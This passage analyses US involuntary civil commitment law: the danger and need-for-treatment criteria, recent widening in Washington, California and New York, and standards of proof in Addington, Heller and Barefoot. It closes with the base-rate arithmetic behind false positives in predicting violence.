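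Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but wrote separately to reject the constitutional right to treatment that the lower court had announced. He thought a legislature could reasonably decide that some people will suffer real harm without shelter, even if no treatment would help them. But he saw the "gravest of constitutional problems" in confining people merely because the state is willing to treat them, regardless of how well they can function. Even Burger, the justice most sympathetic to the hospitals, would therefore have had serious doubts about a law that allowed commitment solely on the basis of a need for treatment.

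### Arguments over the danger test

The argument from liberty against committing people because they need treatment is that this standard has no obvious limit, since many people would benefit from treatment they do not want. Doctors do not detain patients who refuse heart surgery, even though those patients often face a greater risk than Irene does in December.

Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught at Harvard Law School, answered this in 1975 by proposing commitment based on need, but only if a doctor could reliably diagnose a severe illness, the person faced major distress, effective treatment was available, the illness impaired the person's ability to decide about treatment, and a reasonable person would accept the treatment. The heart patient would not qualify, because the illness does not impair the patient's ability to decide. Stone's test considers capacity, which the danger test leaves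 out, and on this point it is closer to soft paternalism than the law that replaced the old need standard. If a court commits a capable man because he may kill himself, he has a stronger objection under Stone's scheme than under most American statutes.

Defenders of the danger test also say that outsiders can check whether it is met. A witness can testify that a man attacked his brother, and a lawyer can cross-examine the witness. Nobody, apparently including O'Connor himself, could check O'Connor's belief that Donaldson would fail outside the hospital. Outsiders do seem able to check whether an attack happened, but the test also requires a court to predict what the man will do next, and clinicians are not very good at such predictions.

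The main objection is that the test makes families wait. Darold Treffert, a Wisconsin psychiatrist, wrote in 1973 of patients "dying with their rights on", after seeing people deteriorate while the new rules kept them out of hospital. Relatives who have watched several relapses often recognise the early signs, but under a strict danger test they can do little until somebody is hurt. The Washington Supreme Court accepted a version of this objection in *LaBelle* (1986). According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report* on a later amendment, the court reasoned that the state could break the cycle of relapse and restore a person to satisfactory functioning by stepping in before a crisis. The court also required a factual basis for any finding of grave disability.

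Civil libertarians reply that this argument assumes early confinement works. If a hospital stabilises a patient for two weeks and then discharges him without support, he will relapse anyway, and he will have lost two weeks and perhaps his trust in doctors. They can also point out that grave disability already covers the worst cases of decline. This second point is weaker where the statute defines grave disability narrowly, as California's did until 2023. Under that definition, a man with untreated psychosis and a gangrenous foot could stay free if he had food, clothes and a room.

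Another objection is that a danger test makes the police the usual route into hospital and leaves harmless people without help, some of whom end up in jail. *The Pendulum Swings* reports that by 1975 the number of inmates with chronic mental illness in five California jails had risen by more than 300% in a decade. The jails attributed this to a lack of community treatment and harsher criminal laws, so commitment criteria can't explain the whole increase. The evidence that criteria affect who gets treated is stronger. Segal, a researcher at Berkeley, compared three countries that were all moving patients out of large hospitals, and found that the criteria in England and Wales selected mainly older women, while the American criteria selected younger men.

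But the test has not limited commitment in the United States to violent people. *Effects of the Dangerousness Standard in Civil Commitment* examined a large statewide sample of people facing commitment. The people courts committed were often a danger to themselves rather than to others, and not in a violent way. Many were not alleged to have behaved dangerously. These findings ease the worry that courts abandon harmless people who need help, but they also weaken the case for the danger test as a firm limit, since courts were evidently bypassing it.

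### Washington widens its law

Washington State's legislature adopted strict commitment criteria in 1973 and relaxed them in 1979, after families and mental health professionals complained that they could not get people admitted. Under the 1973 criteria, grave disability meant danger of serious physical harm from failing to provide for one's essential needs. The Washington State Legislature's *Mental Illness-Commitment, Treatment Procedure* (1979) expanded the definition to include people with "severe deterioration in routine functioning", shown by repeated and escalating loss of control over their thinking or actions, who were not getting care essential to their health or safety. It also extended the danger ground to serious damage to other people's property.

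In December, Irene would not have met the 1973 definition, but she might have met the 1979 one if her confusion was getting steadily worse and she needed care beyond her neighbour's meals.

Mary Durham, a health services researcher, compared the two years before the change with the two years after in *Implications of Need-for-Treatment Laws* (1985). She found that involuntary commitments had risen substantially and that officials relied more on grave disability and less on danger, even for patients who had been violent. Grave disability was probably more convenient, since a petitioner who can prove deterioration does not have to prove a threat. The property clause made little difference. *Use of Summons in Involuntary Civil Commitment*, Durham and Carr's study of the two largest counties, found that officials cited danger to property in about 2% of detentions between 1977 and 1981.

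The rise in commitments left less room for voluntary patients. The state did not add enough beds for the new admissions, and by 1980 its hospitals were overfull. Western State Hospital, which served the whole western half of the state, limited admissions to 90% of capacity. Hospitals must admit committed patients before voluntary ones, and Durham and Pierce (1986) describe a "virtual disappearance" of voluntary patients from the state hospitals. *The impact of broadened civil commitment standards on admissions* found that voluntary admissions fell by less than commitments rose, so relabelling voluntary patients as committed does not explain the whole increase. It also found no apparent change in the type of patient admitted, which is odd if the new law was meant to reach people whom the old one had missed.

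With the law professor John La Fond, Durham used the Washington findings to warn other legislatures against widening their laws. The warning about displaced patients is better supported than the claim that the statute caused the rise in commitments. Durham and Pierce found that commitments were already increasing just before the law changed. *A Ten-Year Study of Civil Commitments in Washington State*, which followed every commitment in one mid-sized county, dates the start of the increase to a year before the legislature acted. Officials may have begun to interpret the old criteria more broadly once the public mood shifted, and the same mood may then have produced the new law. If so, changing a statute's wording matters less than both sides assume.

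Experience in other states also suggests that Washington was unusual. *Need-for-treatment criteria for involuntary civil commitment* examined hospital admissions and patient numbers in eight states that added such criteria between 1975 and 1990, and concluded that there was little reason to expect the deluge that critics predicted from Washington's figures. A shortage of beds could partly explain this finding, since admissions data alone do not distinguish it from restraint by courts.

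### The current widening

California's Senate Bill 43, enacted in 2023, is probably the largest recent change. Grave disability there had meant being unable to provide for one's own food, clothing or shelter, and the bill added personal safety and necessary medical care. It also allowed grave disability to result from a severe substance use disorder, including chronic alcoholism, without any other mental illness. The same criteria apply to conservatorships, which can last much longer than a hold.

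If Irene ate regularly and lived in her own house but forgot her heart pills and left the gas on, she would not have been gravely disabled under California's old definition. She could be under the new one if the court attributed these lapses to a mental disorder. The law let counties postpone the change until 2026, and Los Angeles was among those that did. County officials feared lawsuits, lacked facilities, and worried that staff would use the power mostly against people who were already marginalised.

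New York took a less direct route. In 2022 Mayor Eric Adams told police and outreach workers in New York City that existing law already let them take people to hospital for evaluation if they appeared mentally ill and unable to meet their basic needs, even without a recent dangerous act. In 2025 the state wrote that reading of "substantial risk of harm" into its commitment statute, and Governor Kathy Hochul paired the amendments with money for psychiatric beds, supportive housing and crisis services. Critics answered that officials had always had the legal power but lacked the services. When the mayor's directive took effect, more than 800 people were already waiting for court-ordered outpatient treatment, according to *The Pendulum Swings*.

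On 24 July 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14321, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets* (White House, 2025). He directed the attorney general to seek the reversal of court precedents and the end of court-supervised settlements that impede the commitment of people with mental illness who pose risks to themselves or the public, or who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves. He also offered states help in adopting "maximally flexible" commitment standards, and told four departments to consider giving preference in their grants to states and cities that enforce such standards.

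The order's stated aim, to "restore public order", is a police-power aim, but much of the order relies on a parens patriae test, inability to care for oneself. The combination matters most for a homeless man who is a nuisance but gets by. *Donaldson* protects him from custody without treatment if he can survive safely, and the justices rejected public intolerance as a reason to lock up harmless people. *Donaldson* gives much less protection to somebody who cannot find food or shelter, or to anyone who receives real treatment while confined. States could therefore widen their commitment laws considerably without courts reversing any precedent.

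The order's direct legal force is limited. *The Civil Commitment Executive Order* (National Law Review, 2025) notes that commitment is almost entirely a matter of state law, and the order came with no money for treatment beds. It influences states mainly through grants. According to CBS News' *Trump policy clears way for civil commitment of homeless in some states* (2026), federal agencies had by July 2026 given states a "green light" to use commitment more widely for homeless people with mental illness or substance use problems. CBS News' *Trump's homelessness policy facilitates court-ordered treatment, overhauls federal funding* reports that states had expanded involuntary treatment for homeless people in the year since the order. It is unclear how much of that the order caused, because California and New York had changed their laws before it. Whether the policy covers homeless veterans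 is also in dispute. *Trump is pushing to institutionalize homeless people. That may include veterans* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs denied that it would.

### Criteria or capacity

Three years before Senate Bill 43, California's auditor advised against widening the criteria. The audit team reviewed 60 short-term holds and 60 conservatorship cases in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Shasta counties. They concluded that the existing criteria let professionals and courts place restrictions on the people who needed them, and found "no evidence to justify" a change that could infringe on liberties.

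Los Angeles and San Francisco both disagreed with the auditor about the criteria for holds. The auditor sampled people whom staff had already held. The audit therefore shows that the criteria worked for people inside the system, but it provides much less evidence about people whom the criteria kept out, such as the man with the gangrenous foot.

The findings on capacity do not depend on that sample. People under conservatorship on the state hospitals' waiting list had waited an average of 345 days, and some received care in the meantime that did not meet their needs or fully protect them and others. In Los Angeles, almost 7,400 people went through five or more short-term holds in three years, so the law had not made them too hard to detain. Only 9% of them were enrolled the following year in the county's most intensive community services. About one in four of the people whose conservatorships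 the auditor reviewed returned to a restrictive setting, despite having recovered the ability to meet their basic needs when the conservatorship ended.

Campaigners drew opposite conclusions from the auditor's figures, though both sides could accept them. Jefferson Public Radio (2020) reported that the California Psychiatric Association was sponsoring a bill to let doctors extend some holds by 14 days, while Sally Zinman, who ran an association of mental health programmes led by former patients, said that coercion should never replace voluntary services. A longer hold might give staff time to arrange follow-up care, but only if the county has it available. Without more beds, each person the wider definition adds to a state hospital queue lengthens the wait for those already in it.

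## How sure a court must be: standards of proof

A judge can never be certain whether Irene is dangerous or gravely disabled. The standard of proof is how sure the law requires the judge to be before acting. American courts use three standards. Most lawsuits over money require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means a claim only has to be more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". "Clear and convincing evidence" falls between the two. Lawyers who put a number on it often say about 75%, though courts have not settled on a figure.

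A stricter standard of proof leads to fewer wrongful restrictions but more wrongful releases. Only better evidence can reduce both, so a legislature that sets the standard is choosing how much of one error to accept to avoid the other.

### The error-cost threshold

Let w be the probability, on the evidence, that a restriction is warranted. Let L1 be the loss from a wrongful restriction and L2 the loss from a wrongful release. A judge who restricts will be wrong with probability 1 − w, so the expected loss is (1 − w) × L1. A judge who releases has an expected loss of w × L2. Restricting is the better choice when

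w × L2 > (1 − w) × L1

which rearranges to

w > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If wrongly restricting someone is as bad as wrongly failing to restrict them, the threshold is a probability of 0.5, the preponderance standard. If a wrongful restriction is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, close to what many people mean by proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, credits the approach to Kaplan and Cullison, who worked it out independently in the 1960s.

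The formula counts only mistakes. Critics such as the law professor Laurence Tribe objected that correct decisions also do harm, because somebody who really did need confining still loses their liberty. Jellema tests this objection on an imaginary law that allows up to two years' detention of repeat violent offenders, scoring a wrongful release at −1 and a wrongful detention at −0.7. If only those errors count, the threshold is 41%. Adding a score of −0.35 for each correct detention raises it to about 52%. The simple formula gives the same answer if L2 is the harm that release allows minus the harm done by the restriction that would have prevented it. It then also agrees with the earlier calculation about Irene's nursing home. If moving her were certain to prevent the injury, L1 would be C and L2 would be H − C, so the threshold would be C/H.

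The formula is hard to apply because people disagree about the losses from each kind of error. Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, asked people to compare a needless stay in a psychiatric hospital with an attack by a man with a knife. Most preferred three days in hospital, but a substantial minority preferred the attack. Jellema also describes a survey by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when needed. The median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. In the formula, the former patients' answer gives a threshold above 99% and the psychiatrists' gives 12.5%. Psychiatrists file the petitions, and averaging their answer with the former patients' would not produce a consensus.

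The losses also depend on the restriction. Twenty days in a warm ward might harm Irene much less than another January night outdoors, while a lifetime in a home she hates might harm her more than the accident it prevents. Pennsylvania nevertheless requires clear and convincing evidence for both a 90-day commitment and a guardianship with no end date.

### *Addington v. Texas*

Between 1969 and December 1975, Texas authorities committed Frank Addington temporarily seven times and sent him to Austin State Hospital for indefinite periods three times. That December, police arrested him for "assault by threat" against his mother, and she petitioned for another indefinite commitment. Addington hired a lawyer and contested the petition in a six-day jury trial.

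According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on Justia, Addington had serious delusions, had often threatened his parents and others, taken part in assaults in hospital and badly damaged his apartment and his parents' home. Two psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia and thought he was probably dangerous to himself and others. They recommended a closed ward because he had refused outpatient treatment and escaped from hospitals. Addington disputed none of these events and conceded that he was ill. He argued only that there was no substantial basis for calling him dangerous.

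The trial judge told the jurors to require "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, and they found against Addington. An appeal court reversed the commitment because it thought the state needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Texas Supreme Court restored it, holding that a preponderance of the evidence was enough and that the trial judge's stricter instruction could only have helped Addington.

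In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled, without dissent, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence for involuntary commitment. Chief Justice Burger wrote that individuals should not have to share the risk of error equally with the state when they stand to lose much more. In the formula, this means L1 exceeds L2, so the threshold must be higher than 0.5. Burger also feared that, under a lower standard, jurors might commit someone for a few odd acts of the kind almost everybody does at some time.

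Addington argued for the criminal standard of proof because he stood to lose his freedom indefinitely, like a convicted man, without having been convicted of anything. A federal appeals court in Washington had accepted much the same argument in 1973 in *In Re John Ballay* (reproduced by OpenJurist). In *In re Winship* (1970), the Supreme Court had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a court could judge a juvenile to be delinquent, and had refused to let the state's "civil labels and good intentions" excuse a lower standard. Burger gave several reasons for not extending *Winship* to commitment, some much weaker than others.

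One was that commitment is not punishment. This matters to some extent, because a hospital order does not blame a person as a criminal conviction does. But blame is only part of what a prisoner suffers. *Clear but Unconvincing* (Rein 2021) compares daily life in prisons and hospitals and finds that both have locked doors and staff who decide when people eat and where they sleep. A patient whom the state confines by mistake loses these freedoms whatever the state's motive.

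Burger also thought mistakes would come to light, since doctors keep observing the patient and relatives keep asking questions. If so, L1 is smaller than it looks, because a wrongful commitment will be short. Kenneth Donaldson's case, which the Court had decided four years earlier, weakens this argument, because years of observation and a persistent friend did not get him out. The argument works better for a 20-day order, which ends by itself, than for the indefinite commitment that Addington faced.

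Burger's boldest claim was that it is not much better for a person with a debilitating illness who needs treatment to go free than for a healthy person to be committed. The ill person, he wrote, is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma". There is truth in this, since Irene might have starved if the hospital had sent her home in January. But if wrongful release were as bad as wrongful confinement, the right threshold would be 0.5, which Burger had rejected a few pages earlier. The middle standard requires wrongful confinement to be worse, but not much worse, and he never explains why the ratio should be three to one instead of nine to one.

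He also compared the wrong people, because nobody at the trial thought Addington might be healthy. The court risked confining a sick man who would have hurt no one. *Addington v. Texas*, a law review analysis of the case, interprets the Court as saying that even this man might benefit, because he would receive treatment. That may be true, but then the size of L1 depends on how good the treatment is. The Court did not examine this, although repeated stays in Texas hospitals had not kept Addington well.

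Burger's most influential argument was that criminal courts deal in "specific, knowable facts" whereas psychiatric diagnosis rests on impressions, and that a standard psychiatrists could never meet would keep desperately ill people out of hospital. The law review analysis doubts this contrast, since criminal jurors routinely decide what a defendant intended, which nobody can observe. Rein adds that if experts' opinions are unreliable, the remedy is better assessment, not a lower burden of proof. A stronger objection comes from Burger's own footnote, which lists eight states whose statutes already required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for commitment, along with court decisions from several other places. He replied that their choice did not show the rule would suit every state, but he offered no evidence that commitment had broken down where it applied.

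### *Heller v. Doe*

Kentucky was later among the states that required proof beyond a reasonable doubt to commit a person with mental illness. It required only clear and convincing evidence to commit a person with an intellectual disability, which the statute called "mental retardation". People committed under the lower standard argued that this distinction was irrational, but the Supreme Court upheld the distinction by five votes to four in *Heller v. Doe* (1993).

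The justices disagreed about what a standard of proof is for (the opinions are on FindLaw). Justice Kennedy, for the majority, suggested that intellectual disability is easier to diagnose, since it appears in childhood and leaves years of records, and that its treatment is less invasive. For similar reasons, a legislature might think the person's future behaviour easier to predict. Justice Souter replied in dissent that courts set burdens of proof by how important it is to avoid an error, not how difficult. Otherwise a complicated contract dispute would need more proof than a simple burglary.

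Souter's argument is more convincing. The threshold depends on L1 and L2, and ease of diagnosis changes neither, only how often the evidence will reach the threshold. The Court had also treated the difficulty of psychiatric diagnosis as a reason to accept a lower standard in *Addington*, but in *Heller* it accepted the same difficulty as a justification for a higher one. Kennedy's point about treatment is relevant because milder treatment would reduce L1, but Souter disputed that the treatment was milder, citing a study of institutions in Missouri in which 54% of residents with intellectual disabilities were taking psychotropic drugs. The majority did not have to show that he was wrong, because it was applying the Court's most lenient test, under which a state need not produce any evidence for the distinctions it draws.

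Kentucky also let guardians and close relatives take part in these cases as parties, with the right to call witnesses and to appeal. The majority thought their knowledge would be useful. Souter called a relative who favours commitment a "second prosecutor", and noted that relatives or guardians had applied for or consented to all but one of 431 commitments between 1982 and mid-1985.

### Certainty and the size of the risk

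Burger doubted that a state could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone is "likely to be dangerous". Brooks (2010), a lawyer who had represented patients in commitment cases, thinks in *The Tail Still Wags the Dog* that Burger confused being dangerous with causing harm. A court can be quite sure that a man belongs to a group in which one in ten will attack someone next month, even though nobody can be sure that he will.

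The law therefore has to settle both how large a risk justifies confinement and how sure the court must be that a person's risk is that large. John Monahan and David Wexler distinguished these questions in 1978, and Jellema describes two ways of understanding the second. On Monahan and Wexler's account, the court must be sure of the facts that put a person in a risk group, such as age, diagnosis and past violence. Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, treats the required certainty as confidence in the risk estimate itself. With one instrument for predicting sexual offences, a score has to indicate a risk of about 65% before a court can be 90% confident that the true risk exceeds 50%.

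Requiring "clear and convincing proof" does little to protect harmless people from confinement if the required risk is low. Suppose a statute allows commitment on clear and convincing proof of a 10% risk of serious violence. If a court commits 100 people who each pose exactly that risk, every commitment is correct under the statute, but about 90 of those people would not have committed serious violence.

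The table allows for some mistakes. It assumes that when the court is wrong about a person's risk, the true figure is 2%.

| How often the court is right about the risk | Risk the law requires | Of 100 people held, would have done harm | Would have done none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10% | 8 | 92 |
| 95% | 10% | about 10 | about 90 |
| 75% | 50% | 38 | 62 |
| 95% | 50% | about 48 | about 52 |

Raising the required certainty from 75% to 95% spares two people in the first pair of rows, while raising the required risk from 10% to 50% spares about 30. So Addington could have won his argument about the standard of proof and gained almost nothing if Texas had been free to define danger as a small enough risk.

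A low threshold is sometimes right. Jellema discusses Monahan's suggestion that it might be better to confine ten harmless people for three days than to let one person go free and kill someone. On that weighting, the threshold is about a 9% chance that the person would kill if released. But a legislature that applied this threshold to long commitments would be treating a wrongful release as roughly ten times worse than a wrongful confinement, whereas Burger started from the premise that wrongful confinement is worse.

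Few legislatures have faced the choice, because statutes describe risk in words. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* reports that most states adopted California's term "dangerous", while others refer to a "likelihood" of serious harm. Pennsylvania's test for Irene is tighter than many because it names the harm, sets a 30-day period and requires the harm to be probable. The gap is widest in the laws that let states confine sex offenders after their prison sentences end. Vars thinks that, under the case law, a 1% chance of a future crime could count as clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness. Using assumptions that favoured the government, he calculated the lowest risk that could justify such a commitment. Only one of 20 jurisdictions required anything close to it.

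In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), Monahan and Eric Silver asked 26 judges how likely violence must be to justify a short commitment as a danger to others. The judges as a group chose 26%, but Jellema reports that individual answers ranged from 1% to 56%. The group's threshold implies that a wrongful release is nearly three times as bad as a wrongful commitment, which may be sensible for a few days in hospital. The spread is more troubling, because it means that a person's freedom can depend on which judge hears the case.

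Judges rarely have a numerical estimate of risk. Mossman, Schwartz and Elam (2011), in *Risky Business versus Overt Acts*, found few written decisions in ordinary commitment cases that mentioned a numerical risk instrument, and none that treated one as decisive. Where a statute requires a recent act or threat, the judge still has to estimate how much risk that act or threat indicates.

### What happens at the hearings

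The Court acknowledged in *Addington* that nobody knew how much the wording of a standard affects a jury. The outcome also depends heavily on whether anybody contests the evidence, and before the decision often nobody did. In 1966 the law professor Fred Cohen described a Texas court that had dealt with 40 patients in 75 minutes, less than two minutes each. Dennis Wenger and Richard Fletcher observed 81 hearings for a study they published in 1969, and the average hearing lasted about eight minutes. The court committed 61 of the 66 people without a lawyer and four of the 15 with one. Hearings with a lawyer took almost three times as long. The difference in commitments is very large, but lawyers may not account for all of it, because the people who found them may have been less ill.

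Most states now appoint a lawyer, as Pennsylvania would for Irene, but the lawyer may not contest the case. In the late 1970s the psychologist Norman Poythress taught a group of Texas lawyers how to challenge psychiatric testimony, but found that they behaved in court much like lawyers he had not taught. Many lawyers in these cases believe that their client needs treatment, so they have little reason to attack the evidence. Brooks, who gathered observers' reports from counties in New York, Florida and Illinois over ten years, argues that patients' lawyers often fail to fight and that judges defer to psychiatrists "almost blindly". His own work for patients influences this account, and he chose counties where he could find an observer, so they may not be typical.

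Courts agree with doctors most of the time. *Process analysis of judges' commitment decisions* (1986) covered five Massachusetts judges and 35 patients, and nearly all the hearings ended in commitment. Reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, likewise uphold most petitions to extend an emergency hold. Massachusetts's highest court had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt since 1978, so psychiatrists there evidently satisfied a standard that Burger had feared they could never meet.

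The researchers suggested that psychiatrists might be too cautious and petition only in the clearest cases. If so, judges could examine every case carefully and still grant almost all the petitions. Judges who simply deferred to psychiatrists would also grant almost all of them. Brooks cites a 1982 study by Appelbaum and Robert Hamm in which a substantial share of the patients whom psychiatrists sought to commit did not meet the legal criteria, which makes caution less convincing as a general explanation for the high grant rate.

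Judges may also be answering a different question from the one in the statute. The experienced judges in *Process analysis of judges' commitment decisions* seemed sensitive to the kinds of clinical issues that earlier studies found mattered to psychiatrists. A judge who shares those concerns could sincerely require proof beyond a reasonable doubt in Irene's case and be satisfied to that standard that she would be better off in hospital.

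Brooks's main remedy is to give every patient an independent expert at public expense. Pennsylvania already offers Irene one at the hearing for a 90-day order. A second psychiatrist could examine her and tell the judge that she ate normally until the week before she was found, or that a home aide would be enough. Without that evidence, the judge must decide how sure to be from the hospital's account alone.

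## Predicting danger and the problem of false positives

Most commitment courts never find out whether the people they confined would have hurt anyone. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of Johnnie Baxstrom, which unintentionally gave researchers a way to find out.

Baxstrom was serving two and a half to three years in a New York prison for assault when a prison physician certified him as insane in 1961. The state moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by its prison department, and kept him there after his sentence ended that December. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the US Supreme Court held that this denied him the equal protection of the laws, because other people facing civil commitment in New York could have a jury review the decision, and the state could send them to a prison-run hospital only after a judicial hearing on whether they were dangerous.

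The ruling covered nearly a thousand other patients, and New York moved 967 of them to ordinary mental hospitals. They had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and officials had considered them among the most dangerous patients in the state. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them for four and a half years. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* reports that 20% assaulted somebody during that time, including assaults that caused no injury. Only 24 went back to a secure hospital.

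The researchers also tried to identify the violent minority. In a sample of 98 patients who had left hospital altogether, 14 were arrested or readmitted for violence. Eleven of the 14 were under 50 with a serious criminal record, but so were 25 patients who were not violent. A hospital that kept everyone in this group and released the rest would have been wrong about 28 people (the 25, plus the three violent patients outside the group), compared with 14 if it had released everyone.

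### What the releases show

Critics of the Baxstrom research point out that the patients were middle-aged by 1966, and people tend to become less violent as they age, so doctors could have been right about many of them years earlier. That would excuse the original decisions, but not the years of confinement that followed. Critics also note that after the transfer, many of the patients remained for some time in hospitals where they had treatment and supervision.

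It is also unclear how far anyone had predicted that these patients would be violent. Steadman (2000) said in a later lecture, *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, that two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. In Baxstrom's own case, though, the Supreme Court's opinion describes certificates stating that he was ill and needed hospital care. The judge and the psychiatrists who testified saw no reason why he could not go to an ordinary hospital, but officials had already decided otherwise without a hearing. If his case was typical, the releases show more about how New York sorted its patients than about how well psychiatrists predict violence.

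Pennsylvania had a similar mass release after a federal court ruled in *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971) that the state had unconstitutionally committed patients at Farview, its maximum-security hospital. Thornberry and Jacoby's *The criminally insane* followed the 586 patients who left. According to the psychologist John Monahan, 14% were known to have been violent within four years. This makes it less likely that the New York result was a fluke. But neither study included patients whom doctors had judged safe, so neither can show whether the doctors could tell dangerous patients from safe ones.

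Steadman and Cocozza's next study covered about 250 New York defendants who were charged with felonies and found unfit to stand trial. Two psychiatrists had to say whether each one was dangerous. Over three years, police arrested 14% of the released "dangerous" defendants for a violent crime (13 of 96) and 16% of the released "nondangerous" ones (11 of 70). The "dangerous" group was slightly more assaultive in hospital, but the difference could easily have been chance. This is better evidence against psychiatrists' ability to predict danger than the Baxstrom releases are, because here they had made an explicit prediction about each person. With only 24 arrests, though, the study could have missed moderate predictive skill.

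A Massachusetts team led by the psychiatrist Harry Kozol reported the opposite. Courts had released 49 offenders, mostly sex offenders, whom the team considered dangerous, and 35% of them committed another violent offence. Of the 386 the team had recommended for release, 8% did. Steadman objected that some of the "dangerous" group had been free for about a year longer and so had more time to offend. That is a serious flaw, but the effect of the extra time would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

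### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

Monahan reviewed these studies in *The Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981) and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in at most one of every three predictions of violence. The predictions covered several years and concerned people in institutions who were mentally ill and had already been violent. Lawyers and judges usually left out these qualifications when they repeated his conclusion.

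Two years later it came before the Supreme Court in a death penalty case. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. The same jury then had to decide whether he would probably commit further violence and remain a threat to society (*Barefoot v. Estelle*, 1983). The state called two psychiatrists who had never examined him and who answered hypothetical questions about a man with his history. According to Perlin's *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (2024), the jury heard there was a "100% chance" of more crimes if he went free. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three.

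In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the US Supreme Court allowed the psychiatric testimony about future danger by six votes to three, and Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. The Court held that the ordinary rules for expert evidence applied even in a capital case, and that an expert did not have to examine the defendant. Justice White, for the majority, observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong about future danger, only that they were wrong most of the time. He trusted cross-examination to expose bad predictions. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, could accept such testimony in a routine lawsuit over money, but not when a life was at stake.

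White also noted that if these predictions were too unreliable for a court to hear, civil commitment would be open to challenge too. He was right, and some lawyers had been counting on it. In the mid-1970s, Alberta Lessard's lawyer told Steadman that her side had pressed for a danger test partly because they knew no evidence of dangerousness would meet a proper standard of proof. Ten years after *Barefoot*, when the Court upheld Kentucky's law in *Heller v. Doe*, it too called psychiatric predictions of violence inaccurate.

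### The arithmetic of rare events

How often psychiatrists are "wrong two times out of three" depends at least as much on how common violence is among the people they assess as on how well they predict it.

Suppose officials use a test to screen 10,000 people, 3% of whom would do serious harm if left alone (the base rate). The test flags 75% of the people who would do harm (its sensitivity) and clears 75% of those who would not (its specificity).

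- Of the 300 who would do harm, the test flags 225 and misses 75.
- Of the 9,700 who would not, it clears 7,275 and flags 2,425.

The test flags 2,650 people, of whom 225 would have done harm, so its positive predictive value is 8.5%. The other 2,425 are false positives. Under the threshold from the discussion of proof, confining everyone the test flags would make sense only if a wrongful release were at least about 11 times as bad as a wrongful confinement.

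In general, if b is the base rate,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Better sensitivity hardly helps. If a test caught all 300 harmful people but still flagged 2,425 harmless ones, only 11% of the people it flagged would be harmful. Specificity matters far more because harmless people outnumber harmful ones by 32 to one. The table keeps sensitivity at 75%.

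| Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who would do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 225 | 2,425 | 8.5% |
| 90% | 225 | 970 | 19% |
| 97.7% | 225 | 223 | 50% |
| 99.2% | 225 | 78 | 74% |
| 99.8% | 225 | 19 | 92% |

The test would have to clear nearly 98% of harmless people for more than half of its flags to be correct. It would have to clear 99.8% to reverse the original result, with about 92% of its flags correct.

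The same test's flags are correct much more often where harm is common. At a base rate of 25% half of them are correct, and at 50% three-quarters are. When the police find someone like Irene outdoors in January after days without food, serious harm is likely, so the doctor who examines her starts from a high base rate. A programme that scored every pensioner in her county for the risk of self-neglect would start from a low one and mostly flag people who would not come to serious harm.

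### The metal-detector argument

In *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, Mossman (2000) argues that Monahan's summary made clinicians look worse than they are, and he compares them to an airport metal detector. Suppose one passenger in a thousand carries a weapon, and the detector catches 99.9% of the weapons and stays silent for 90% of unarmed passengers. Out of a million passengers, it will catch 999 of the 1,000 who are armed and sound about 100,000 false alarms. About 99% of its alarms are false, even though it is good at detecting metal. A broken detector that never sounded would be right more often, because 99.9% of passengers are unarmed.

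Mossman prefers a measure that does not depend on the base rate, the area under the curve (AUC). If you pick one person who turned out to be violent and one who did not, the AUC is the chance that the method gave the violent person the higher score. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.0. For four of the early studies, Mossman could estimate it from the published results:

| Study | AUC |
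|---|---|
| Cocozza and Steadman's felony defendants | 0.48 |
| Steadman's study of Patuxent, a Maryland institution | 0.58 |
| Kozol's Massachusetts offenders | 0.76 |
| Maryland's own report on Patuxent | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.67 |

On average, clinicians did better than chance, but only the last two studies were clearly above it, and one of those was Kozol's, which had uneven follow-up times. Predictions over a few days or months did about as well as the long-term ones, with averages of 0.69 and 0.72. Many clinicians expect short-term predictions to be much better. This result is some evidence against the idea that emergency holds avoid the problem of false positives because they require predictions only a few days ahead.

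The argument successfully defends clinicians' skill, but it does not justify confining the people they flag, and Mossman does not use it that way. He says that a false alarm at the airport is a minor inconvenience. The passenger empties their pockets, and a guard quickly finds the belt buckle. A psychiatric hospital has no equally quick check. A second psychiatrist can help, but often works from the same file and history. Even if a second 75% test were independent of the first, only about 22% of the people who failed both would have done harm.

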